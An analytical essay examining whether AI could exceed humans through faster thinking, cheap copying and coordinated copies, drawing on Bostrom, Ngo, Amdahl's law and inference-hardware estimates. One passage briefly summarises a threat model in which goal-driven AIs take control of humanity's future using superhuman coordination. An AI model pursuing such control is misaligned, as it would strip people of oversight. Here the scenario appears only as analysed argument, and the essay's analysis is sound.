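# Speed, copying and coordination as reasons to expect AI to surpass humans

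## What the argument claims and what would count as surpassing humans

One argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concludes that machines could exceed human capability without thinking much better than people do. With a lot of hardware, a system about as able as a skilled professional would be enough, because software has properties that people lack. Its owners can run it faster, copy it cheaply, give every copy what one copy has learned, and have the copies work together in large groups.

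The argument is older than the systems to which people now apply it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses "any man however clever". In the passage quoted in the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, such a machine pulls ahead by designing better machines, with no mention of copying. The economist Robin Hanson put copying at the centre in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An upload is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson's essay is perhaps the cleanest statement of the case because uploads start out no cleverer than their originals, and nearly all the dramatic effects he describes come from running them faster and copying them. A copy of a contract lawyer, for example, would not have to grow up or go to law school. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages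 of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed both uploads and AI that engineers design from scratch, and listed copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills as separate advantages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary that writers still use. The AI researcher Richard Ngo reworked the case with modern machine learning in mind in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), and argued that replication and cultural learning among many AIs would matter in going from human-level ability to far beyond it.

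### Weights, copies and agents

Most of the present evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network over enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further rounds of training reward good answers and finished tasks. What the model learns in training is stored in the weights.

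Inference means running a trained model to get output, and it normally doesn't change the weights. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It usually writes them one after another, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A model's serial speed is the rate at which one copy completes steps that must follow one another.

A copy is one running instance of a model. An operator can make another without further training by loading the same weights onto more hardware, and the new copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Copies can hold different text in memory, so two of them will differ once one has read a contract and the other a laboratory log. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, planning, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and acting on the results. An agent group, which many sources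 call a "swarm", consists of several agents that work on one task and can exchange messages or files.

Two measures help avoid overstating the argument. The first is individual quality, which is how hard a problem one copy can solve when it has ample time. The second is the number of digital workers, where one digital worker is the amount of inference that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the model can already do. Speed and copying add digital workers but do not, by themselves, improve individual quality.

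### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build an AI system about as capable as a skilled person across a wide range of cognitive work.
2. Its operators can run the system faster than people think, run many copies at once, pass what one copy learns to the others, and organise the copies into working groups.
3. These gains multiply one another.
4. So the system as a whole exceeds humans, even if no copy is much cleverer than a person.

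Premise 1 is an assumption, and nothing in the argument supports it. Writers also differ on how strong it should be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching a skilled person in every trade. According to the report, the first such system would already be superhuman at many tasks, because present models are strong in some areas long before they are adequate in all of them.

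Premise 2 bundles four claims that can fail separately. Copying might be cheap and pooled learning hard, for instance.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose a copy works ten times as fast as a person and an operator runs a thousand copies. Multiplying gives the labour of ten thousand people, but that figure is right only if the work divides into a thousand pieces, no piece has to wait for another, the copies spend no time explaining things to each other, and the thousandth copy contributes something that the first 999 did not. The figure therefore measures input, and the output depends on the task.

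Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that more instances of the same system would not raise an individual model's intelligence, but could still be enough to run large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable. They treat how to organise such a collective as a separate question.

A deeper worry is that one copy may be unable to do some tasks at all. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) expects that in most cases the bottleneck is whether a system can perform a task in the first place; if it can, it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. This makes it feasible to run many copies on tasks the model has mastered, but the copies are close to useless for other tasks. A commenter on the post argued that if GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could not answer a question in string theory in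 five minutes, it probably could not answer it in a thousand years either. The same commenter described spending a month or two on an unusual laser sensor and developing concepts specific to that device, which let him answer design questions at once. In his view, the achievement was developing those concepts, and a system unable to do that would gain nothing from having more months.

That exchange concerned the models of 2023, and extra running time has become more useful since. Genewein and colleagues list faster and more extensive internal processing among the advantages that grow with computing power, even with diminishing returns. So speed and quality overlap a little. We can still separate them by defining individual quality as what a copy can do with ample time, because running a copy faster then lets it reach that limit sooner without raising it.

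### Three bars

The conclusion in premise 4 is incomplete unless it specifies which humans AI would surpass. Definitions often leave this open. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", which could mean surpassing one scientist or all of science. Surpassing one expert, a large organisation, and humanity as a whole are worth treating as three separate bars.

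*Clarifying and predicting AGI* gives a usable definition of surpassing a single expert. In it, Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at most white-collar tasks of the kind that doctors and lawyers do in an hour. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at supervising large projects or writing a new operating system. Ngo compares AI with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating them means little.

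Someone who accepts premise 1 has already accepted most of what this bar requires. A system that matches the expert but works faster does better wherever time matters, and even small advantages add up. Sotala points out that a 10% speed advantage is worth more than an extra month every year. But outperforming one expert proves rather little, since companies, universities and governments routinely do it. Sotala reports that James Bach objected on these grounds, arguing that human organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would give them more power, but not a different kind of power.

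Sotala replies that organisations have only some of these advantages. Hiring lets them do more work in parallel but does not increase their serial speed. They become less efficient as they grow, and smaller interest groups within them can redirect them towards those groups' own goals. This reply is reasonable but partial, and it assumes that groups of copies avoid these problems.

Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform a large organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also finish sooner, say by a factor of ten or more. The human group is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. It may use only the technology and culture of 2010, so it cannot win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

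If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the humans put in 300,000 expert-years. A system that had to supply the same labour in one year would need 300,000 digital workers of expert quality, assuming no efficiency was lost in dividing the work. Because that number is finite, facts about speed, hardware and coordination are more useful for judging whether AI could meet this bar than for judging the others. The same researchers considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They set it aside, partly because people who use AI become more capable themselves, which could raise the bar much higher.

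Ngo's 2020 bar is higher again, requiring a system to do better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n humans working together for time t, and in this notation he typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. No experiment could test this directly, because humanity has never coordinated on anything to that degree. The bar is also not higher than the one for organisations in every respect, because a decade allows a long chain of experiments, each depending on the last, which eight billion people could not necessarily compress into a year. Matching the number of humans would take billions of digital workers, but most people would add very little on most problems, so the head count overstates the difficulty by an unknown amount.

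How the argument bears on AI risk depends on what counts as surpassing humans. Ngo's wider case has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and they would then gain control of humanity's future. Speed, copying and coordination support the premise about intelligence. They have no bearing on whether AIs will have goals of their own, or what those goals would be. A million tireless copies that did exactly as their users asked would satisfy the intelligence premise without supporting either premise about goals. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident in the intelligence premise, followed by the premise about control, for which he does mention superhuman coordination as one of the means.

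### Bostrom's three forms and ten advantages

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The argument concerns speed and collective superintelligence, with quality held near the human level.

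Greater speed and greater numbers are far from interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups need work that can be split into parallel parts, they have more communication overhead, and their members work no faster than before. The guide infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It mentions a possible exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but questions it because a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn. The exception is even weaker for copies of one model. Hanson had already noted that a large family of copies would think less diversely and might do badly in trades that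 reward creativity.

Bostrom also replies to those who think only quality matters. He argues that the three forms are directly good at different things, but each could eventually produce the others, so all of them can indirectly reach the same tasks. For example, a large, fast workforce of human quality could do the research that leads to better minds. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because the workforce then surpasses humans through an invention it has yet to make. How long that invention would take is an open question.

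Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, has ten entries. Five concern hardware: faster components (transistors against neurons), faster internal communication, room for many more components, greater storage, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. Five concern software: ease of editing, duplication, shared goals, shared memory, and new specialised modules. Editing and new modules would mainly make minds better, so they belong to the quality route. Duplication, shared goals and shared memory are the core of the argument from numbers. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with one common goal, free of the internal conflicts of human groups. He also imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases so that each knows what any of them learned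 in the previous hour. He says this synchronisation would require the minds to store what they know in a standard format, so arbitrary pairs of systems could not do it.

A dozen years later, Genewein and colleagues compiled a comparable list of six advantages: input and output speed, processing speed, working memory and memorisation, the ability to move between computers, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. They left out shared goals, which Sotala and Bostrom had both included on the view that nearly identical copies could work in harmony. Of all the advantages listed, shared goals are the one that copying a file least obviously guarantees.

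### Amdahl's law

Alongside the advantages, Genewein and colleagues describe limits that apply to any intelligence, two of which concern speed. However fast an AI thinks, experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time, and moving matter, which includes building things, takes time and energy.

A formula from computer engineering, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, states the cost of waiting exactly. Suppose a share w of a job cannot go any faster, and the remaining share, 1 − w, runs s times faster. If the whole job once took one unit of time, it now takes w + (1 − w)/s. The whole therefore runs

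1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. Take a project of ten days, two of them spent waiting for a laboratory, so that w = 0.2. Speed up the other eight days by a factor of 100 and they shrink to about two hours. The project still takes 2.08 days, and the gain is 4.8. At a factor of 1,000 it is 4.98. However large s becomes, the gain can never exceed 1/w, which here is 5. Cutting the laboratory's two days to one would raise the ceiling to 9, since one day in nine would then be waiting, measured against the shorter project; against the original ten days the ceiling becomes 10.

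Amdahl was writing about processors working side by side, and Sotala gives the law in that form, with the number of processors in place of s. The law therefore covers copies as well as speed, as long as the copies share the divisible part of the job perfectly. Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson. People who get more processors usually take on a larger problem instead of running the same one in less time, and the part that can run in parallel grows while the fixed part stays about the same. In the example, a team that kept its ten-day schedule could fit 800 days' worth of thinking around the two days in the laboratory. Amdahl's law limits how soon a given job ends, but the value of the extra 792 days of thought depends on whether the project was short of thinking or short of laboratory results.

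## How much faster than a person an AI system can think

In Amdahl's law, s is the factor by which the thinking in a project speeds up. Comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer suggests a value in the millions. According to a passage from Bostrom's book reproduced by AI Impacts, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light, which can carry signals between processors, is about 2.5 million times as fast.

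These ratios are a poor guide to the speed of thought, because they leave out how much each system does at once and how much work a thought requires. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using nearly 100 billion of them in parallel. Bostrom points out that it has to, since anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. A processor that did one operation per cycle at 2 GHz would take between 50 seconds and five minutes to write one token. AI chips are fast enough to be usable only because they also do a huge number of operations at once.

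A better measure is how fast a model writes tokens, and there the usual limit is memory.

### How a model writes a token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the process roughly as follows for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model with a trillion weights.

1. The chips process the whole prompt at once and save intermediate results for every token in it. This store, the cache, lets later tokens draw on earlier text without repeating the calculation.
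2. To write a token, the chips read the weights they need from memory.
3. They also read the cache.
4. They do the arithmetic, one layer of the network after another, and the result is the next token. Its own intermediate results go into the cache, and the process returns to step 2.

The first step is quick because the chips can work on thousands of tokens together. On a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, the idealised calculation gives about a millisecond for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Writing is much slower, since every token needs its own pass through steps 2 to 4. The chips can do the arithmetic faster than memory can supply the numbers, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. This puts a simple upper limit on speed:

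tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth here is the rate at which data moves from memory to the part of the chip that calculates. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists a bandwidth of 8 TB, or 8,000 GB, a second for Nvidia's B200. If a model has to read 100 GB for each token (for example, 200 billion weights at half a byte each), a chip with that bandwidth can do this 80 times a second, so the model writes at most 80 tokens a second.

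Spreading the weights over several chips raises the limit, because each chip reads only its share. The 72-chip rack could in principle read all 500 GB of Kimi K2.6 in 0.87 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,150 tokens a second. Real racks are much slower. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of the model's near-identical predecessor, it found that the chips achieved about 30% of their nominal bandwidth and that each token carried a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, from communication between chips and other overheads. That delay alone would limit the rate to 200 steps a second.

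Operators can use speculative decoding to get more than one token per step. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI finds that this roughly triples writing speed when memory is the limit.

### Sharing the chips

Operators serve users in batches because giving each user a whole rack, though fast, would be prohibitively expensive. At each step, the chips read the model's weights once and use them to generate one token for every user in the batch, so the users share the cost of each read.

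For Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's idealised formula says that a batch of B users gets its answers in 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The 869 is mostly the time for reading the weights, which is the same for any number of users, and the 0.5B is the time for reading each user's cache. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and the batch takes 1.5B milliseconds. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

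| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |

Serving 870 users at once instead of one cuts each user's speed by a third and divides the cost of a token by about 580. Beyond that point, a bigger batch only makes everyone slower. In practice, though, the fixed delay makes still larger batches worthwhile, and individual speeds end up far below those in the table. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. The speed of a commercial model is therefore partly a business decision, and the same hardware could often serve fewer people faster.

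Serving users in batches helps less when each user has a lot of text in memory, because the chips must read a separate cache for each one. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck falls from about 870 to 130. This affects agents most, since their working text grows with every action. *Heterogeneous Computing* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that a coding agent's text can quickly reach 300,000 tokens, and in some cases more than a million, at which point the hardware spends most of its time moving data. So an agent tends to become slower or more expensive the longer it works on a task.

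Long prompts also delay the start of an answer. Epoch AI measured this delay in four models. In two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, each extra stretch of text added more delay than the one before, while in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, each added roughly the same delay.

Dean's forecast, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, illustrates the trade-off between speed and numbers with a hypothetical model of ten trillion weights. The model runs on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that a leading AI company might have in 2027. The company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The slow arrangement produces nearly 20 million tokens a second in total and the fast one 1.35 million, so a thirtyfold gain in speed reduces total output by more than 90%. The real loss is probably larger, because the calculation for the fast arrangement assumes that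 communication between chips causes no delay. Speed and copying compete for the same hardware, even though the argument presents them as separate advantages, so multiplying the highest speed by the largest number of copies counts the same chips twice.

### Measured speeds

In autumn 2026 the most capable models wrote fewer than 100 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares commercial models, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 83, Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 and GPT-6 Astra at 79, the last two at their highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5.1 ran at 55 to 65, depending on the setting.

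Some models are far quicker. Celeris-1 reached 1,663 tokens a second and K2 Horizon reached 681. But K2 Horizon scored 18 on the site's index of intelligence, against 57 to 59 for the three leaders, and Celeris-1 had no score. These models therefore aren't evidence that a strong system could think that fast.

These speeds also change over time. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, an earlier comparison by Artificial Analysis, reported only 54 tokens a second for Astra at its highest setting. OpenAI has presumably changed how it serves the model since then.

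Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Anthropic attributes this to a faster inference configuration but gives no details; smaller batches would be one obvious way to do it. OpenAI promises the same speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Fast mode*, at twice the standard price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when Anthropic introduced the option with Opus 4.6, it cost up to six times the standard rate, or $150 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. Anthropic has since listed $40 for the Opus 5 generation.

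The largest speed gain for a strong model came from using different chips. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI announced a service for a small group of customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. It uses hardware from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. In the Cerebras blog post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) explains that each wafer has 44 GB of on-chip memory. The model's weights stay there, so the machine doesn't have to load them from outside memory, which is slow.

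Dean puts the bandwidth of the current Cerebras wafer at 21,000 TB a second, about 2,600 times that of a B200 and 36 times that of the 72-chip rack. The gain in tokens was much smaller than either ratio, presumably because other delays limit the speed once memory is no longer the bottleneck. Memory capacity is also a problem. A 500 GB model would need at least 12 wafers for its weights alone, and each costs $2–3 million, according to Dean. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*, but nobody has yet measured that speed.

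### From tokens to hours of work

Epoch AI uses about 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought. At three quarters of a word per token, this is a little over 8 tokens a second, or about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dean assumes about ten words, or 13 tokens, a second. On Epoch AI's figure, a model that writes 80 tokens a second thinks about ten times as fast as a person, and one that writes 750 thinks about 90 times as fast.

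Comparing speeds alone is not enough, because a model may need many more tokens than a person to reach the same result. Epoch AI looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On a task that took a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would use only about 30,000 in that time. The table below divides GPT-5's token counts by three writing speeds: the illustrative 80 tokens a second, the same speed in a fast mode, and the Cerebras maximum.

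| Tokens per second | Speed relative to human thinking | Time for 100,000 tokens | Time for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 times | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 200 | 24 times | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 750 | 90 times | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

At ordinary speeds, the tenfold advantage shrinks to about threefold in the best case, and in the worst case the model is more than three times slower than the person. Even at 750 tokens a second, the model does an hour's worth of human work only about 3 to 27 times faster than the person.

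These numbers are rough and could be wrong in either direction. The token counts come from a 2025 model doing software tasks, and later models may need more or fewer. The calculation assumes the model generated all the tokens, but models process input much faster than they generate output, so the true times may be shorter. The number of tokens that corresponds to a given amount of human thinking time also varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so there is probably no single speed-up for all cognitive work.

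The number of tokens a model uses depends partly on its effort setting. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at its highest, and its score rose from 35 to 58. The price per token was presumably the same, so most of the difference in cost must have come from extra tokens. At the highest setting, the model reasoned for 644 seconds before it began to answer. If it generated tokens at its measured speed of 97 a second, it used about 62,000 tokens, or two hours of thinking at the human rate.

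Waiting for tools also reduces the gain. In Cerebras's own tests on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than at standard speed, as Er reports, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times faster. If the full factor of 14 applied, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on something other than writing tokens, such as running programs. Then even infinitely fast writing would speed up the whole task by less than nine times. The real share may be smaller, because 14 is a maximum. Cerebras sells the chips, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

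### What only serial speed provides

When each step of a problem depends on the one before, even a modest gain in serial speed helps more than any number of extra copies. A million tokens of such reasoning takes three and a half hours at 80 tokens a second, however many copies the operator has, but only 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second.

In a lot of difficult thinking, each step depends on the results of earlier ones. A programmer looking for a fault needs the result of one test to choose the next, and the later parts of a long proof use what the earlier parts established. Bostrom makes a related point about computing in the passage on AI Impacts. He says that many of the most important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, and that brains are bad at running long sequences of operations quickly. Ordinary software already does this well, so an AI that can write and run programs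 gets some of the benefit even if its own reasoning is slow.

The value of faster thinking is easiest to see when time is short. OpenAI describes its engineers using Ultrafast mode during outages to read logs and choose the next check. A hundred slower copies could read a hundred logs at once, but the diagnosis would still move from guess to check to new guess at the speed of a single copy. The same is true of defending a network during an attack, another use Er gives.

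Extra speed also makes longer reasoning practical. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index and took about two seconds to start answering. At maximum effort, it scored 57 and took about four minutes. If the model wrote ten times as fast, that four-minute wait would fall to about 24 seconds, and people could get its best answers in situations where nobody would wait four minutes.

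Very long chains of thought are limited by how much text a model can hold, which is about a million tokens for the leading models. A copy that writes continuously at 80 tokens a second fills that space in three and a half hours, and at 750 it does so in 22 minutes, after which the system has to discard or summarise earlier text. A person who works on a problem for a year keeps learning from it. A copy that runs a hundred times as fast also fills its memory a hundred times as soon, so speed alone doesn't let it do a year of human thinking in four days. How serious this is depends on how well notes and summaries preserve the important information, and on whether developers find better ways for copies to learn while they work.

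### The speed explosion

Faster thinkers might also design faster hardware. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that AIs of human ability take over that work. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

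2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In this model, speed after n doublings is 2ⁿ times the original and the time elapsed is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Chalmers distinguishes this speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, Good's idea that clever machines will design cleverer ones. Either could happen without the other, and a speed explosion doesn't require individual machines to think better.

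Chalmers says that speed would not literally become infinite, because relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, would stop the process at some point. For example, light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz processor and 0.15 millimetres in a cycle a thousand times shorter, so a machine whose parts have to exchange signals every cycle must shrink as it speeds up. Chalmers still thinks that speed could go far beyond the human level before such limits apply, since human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

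The argument runs into trouble much earlier than that. By the tenth doubling, the AIs would have about a day and a half to design a new generation of processors, manufacture it and move onto it. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturing and installation take three of the original 24 months, and that faster thinking can't shorten them. Then no doubling can take less than three months, so speed would grow at most sixteenfold a year, which is still extraordinary, but it would never become infinite.

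The assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work is just as important. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the added work cancels out the AIs' extra speed, and every doubling still takes two years. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 article is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its reasoning from hardware trends. Chalmers himself thought software was a bigger obstacle to human-level AI than hardware.

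Faster chips also may not make a model think correspondingly faster. Zhao and Liu observe that arithmetic capacity is growing much faster than memory or the links between chips, and memory usually limits how fast a model writes tokens. On Dean's figures, memory bandwidth slightly more than doubled between Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, and the B200 of 2025 and 2026, but developers can use such a gain to run a larger model no faster than the old one. Putting memory on the chip itself increased bandwidth much more, but a manufacturer can make that design change only once. Dean expects the 2027 version of the Cerebras wafer to have about 1.6 times the bandwidth of the present one.

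## How many copies of one system could run

An operator can use chips to make one copy of a system faster or to run more copies. For work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering a million customers' questions, the number of copies matters more than the speed of each one. The number an operator can run depends on the cost of each extra copy.

### Why copying is cheap

A developer pays for training once, however many copies then use the weights. Epoch AI contrasts the tens of thousands of chips that commonly train a leading model with the few dozen that run it. The average cost of an hour's work is

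F/H + v

where F is the cost of training, H is the number of hours of work that all the copies do between them, and v is the cost of the inference that does one hour's work. Suppose training costs $1 billion. If the copies do a million hours of work, training adds $1,000 to the cost of each hour. If they do 14 billion hours, which is what seven million people do in a year of 2,000 working hours, it adds seven cents. That leaves v, which Epoch AI puts at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 on a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour, at $50 to $100 in pay.

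With people, the training cost F recurs for every worker, because each one takes about two decades to raise and school. Better textbooks help, but every student still has to read them. Spending a billion dollars on educating one accountant would make no sense, whereas spending the same amount on a model could pay for itself if the model did enough accounting.

An extra copy often needs no more chips, because it can join a batch that is already running. A company that had trained a model the size of Kimi K2.6 on 72,000 chips could arrange them into 1,000 racks and run about 870 copies on each, the ideal batch size, for a total of 870,000 copies if their texts were short. So anyone who can train such a model already has the hardware to run a very large number of copies.

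Extra training can also let each copy run on less computing power. A developer can train a small model for longer until it matches a bigger one, or train it on the bigger one's output. In Epoch AI's simple model, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the computing power spent on inference, T is the amount spent on training, and c measures how well training substitutes for inference. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both I and T gives a developer four times the output, because it has twice the inference capacity and each piece of work needs half as much. This substitution usually works only over a few factors of ten. Epoch AI's model also assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much, which is reasonable for separate jobs but doubtful for a joint project.

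### What an operator can copy

An operator can copy a system's working state as well as its weights. This state consists of the text the system has read and written so far, the associated cache, and the files and programs it has open. If an agent spends an hour reading a company's accounts, the operator can save its state and start 50 copies from that point, which no employer can do with a person who has just read them. Each copy can then look into a different subsidiary without repeating the reading.

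Providers already reuse stored text in this way on a large scale, though mostly to continue one agent's work rather than to run more copies of it. More than 85% of the tokens that agents processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Copying an agent does not copy the parts of its situation that are outside the computer, so fifty copies of an agent that runs a laboratory still have one laboratory, and fifty copies of a negotiator face the same client.

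Copying can also make the average worker as good as the best one. The best surgeon in a country can perform only one operation at a time, so most patients see someone else. The owner of the best-performing model can put a copy of it in every post, though all the copies will share its weaknesses. In practice, a company will often prefer a weaker model that does the job for a tenth of the price, and different models may be best at different jobs.

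### Counting workers by their tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI had the hardware to deploy. It divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models write in a day by the number needed to do one person's work for a day.

For the daily total, it used two methods.

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, some 44% of all its computing power. Assuming that inference achieves 5–30% of the chips' peak arithmetic, they perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, this gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
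2. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again for customers who reach the models through their own software, this gives 20 trillion tokens.

A mixture of the two has a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI saw some support for this estimate in the fact that Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day. The support is weak because such totals very likely include the text that models read, as Epoch AI later noted about a newer Google figure, and models usually read far more than they write.

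The number of tokens equivalent to one worker's day is harder to estimate. At the human thinking speed of 240,000 tokens a day, 19 trillion tokens make about 80 million workers, but this treats one of GPT-5's tokens as worth one token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined both approaches and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

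The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so the exact median of 7 million deserves little weight. It is more useful for comparison with human workforces. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million people, and all the leading AI companies together have something like 10,000. But the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million.

The estimate covers only tasks the model can already do, and the workers it counts were mostly busy. The second method starts from messages that customers were already sending, so moving the workers to a new project would have meant taking them away from those customers.

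Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 80 tokens a second, that would take 2.75 million copies running at once, not 7 million. A copy that works day and night can do more than one person's work, or less if the work takes a lot of tokens.

### Measuring against the brain

An older method compares operations instead of counting tokens. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio between the two figures is 70.

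Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method assumes a brain that runs 24 hours a day, while the token method counts eight-hour days. If both methods count eight hours, the brain method implies that the same chips could supply about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

The remaining gap could mean that GPT-5 does these tasks with less computation than a brain uses, or that the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ is too high. Epoch AI itself says the brain's figure is hard to estimate. For tasks that models can do today, token counts are clearly the better guide, since they come from models that finished the work. The brain figure still has some value as a warning, because a future system that could do everything a professional does might need much more computation per hour than GPT-5 uses for debugging. If so, fewer copies of the first such system could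 run than today's token counts suggest.

### Larger fleets and different units

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many agents the world's new hardware could support. They started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From actual and projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027, they calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's research listing, *Economic impact of AI*, gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the central estimate is about 1.9 billion.

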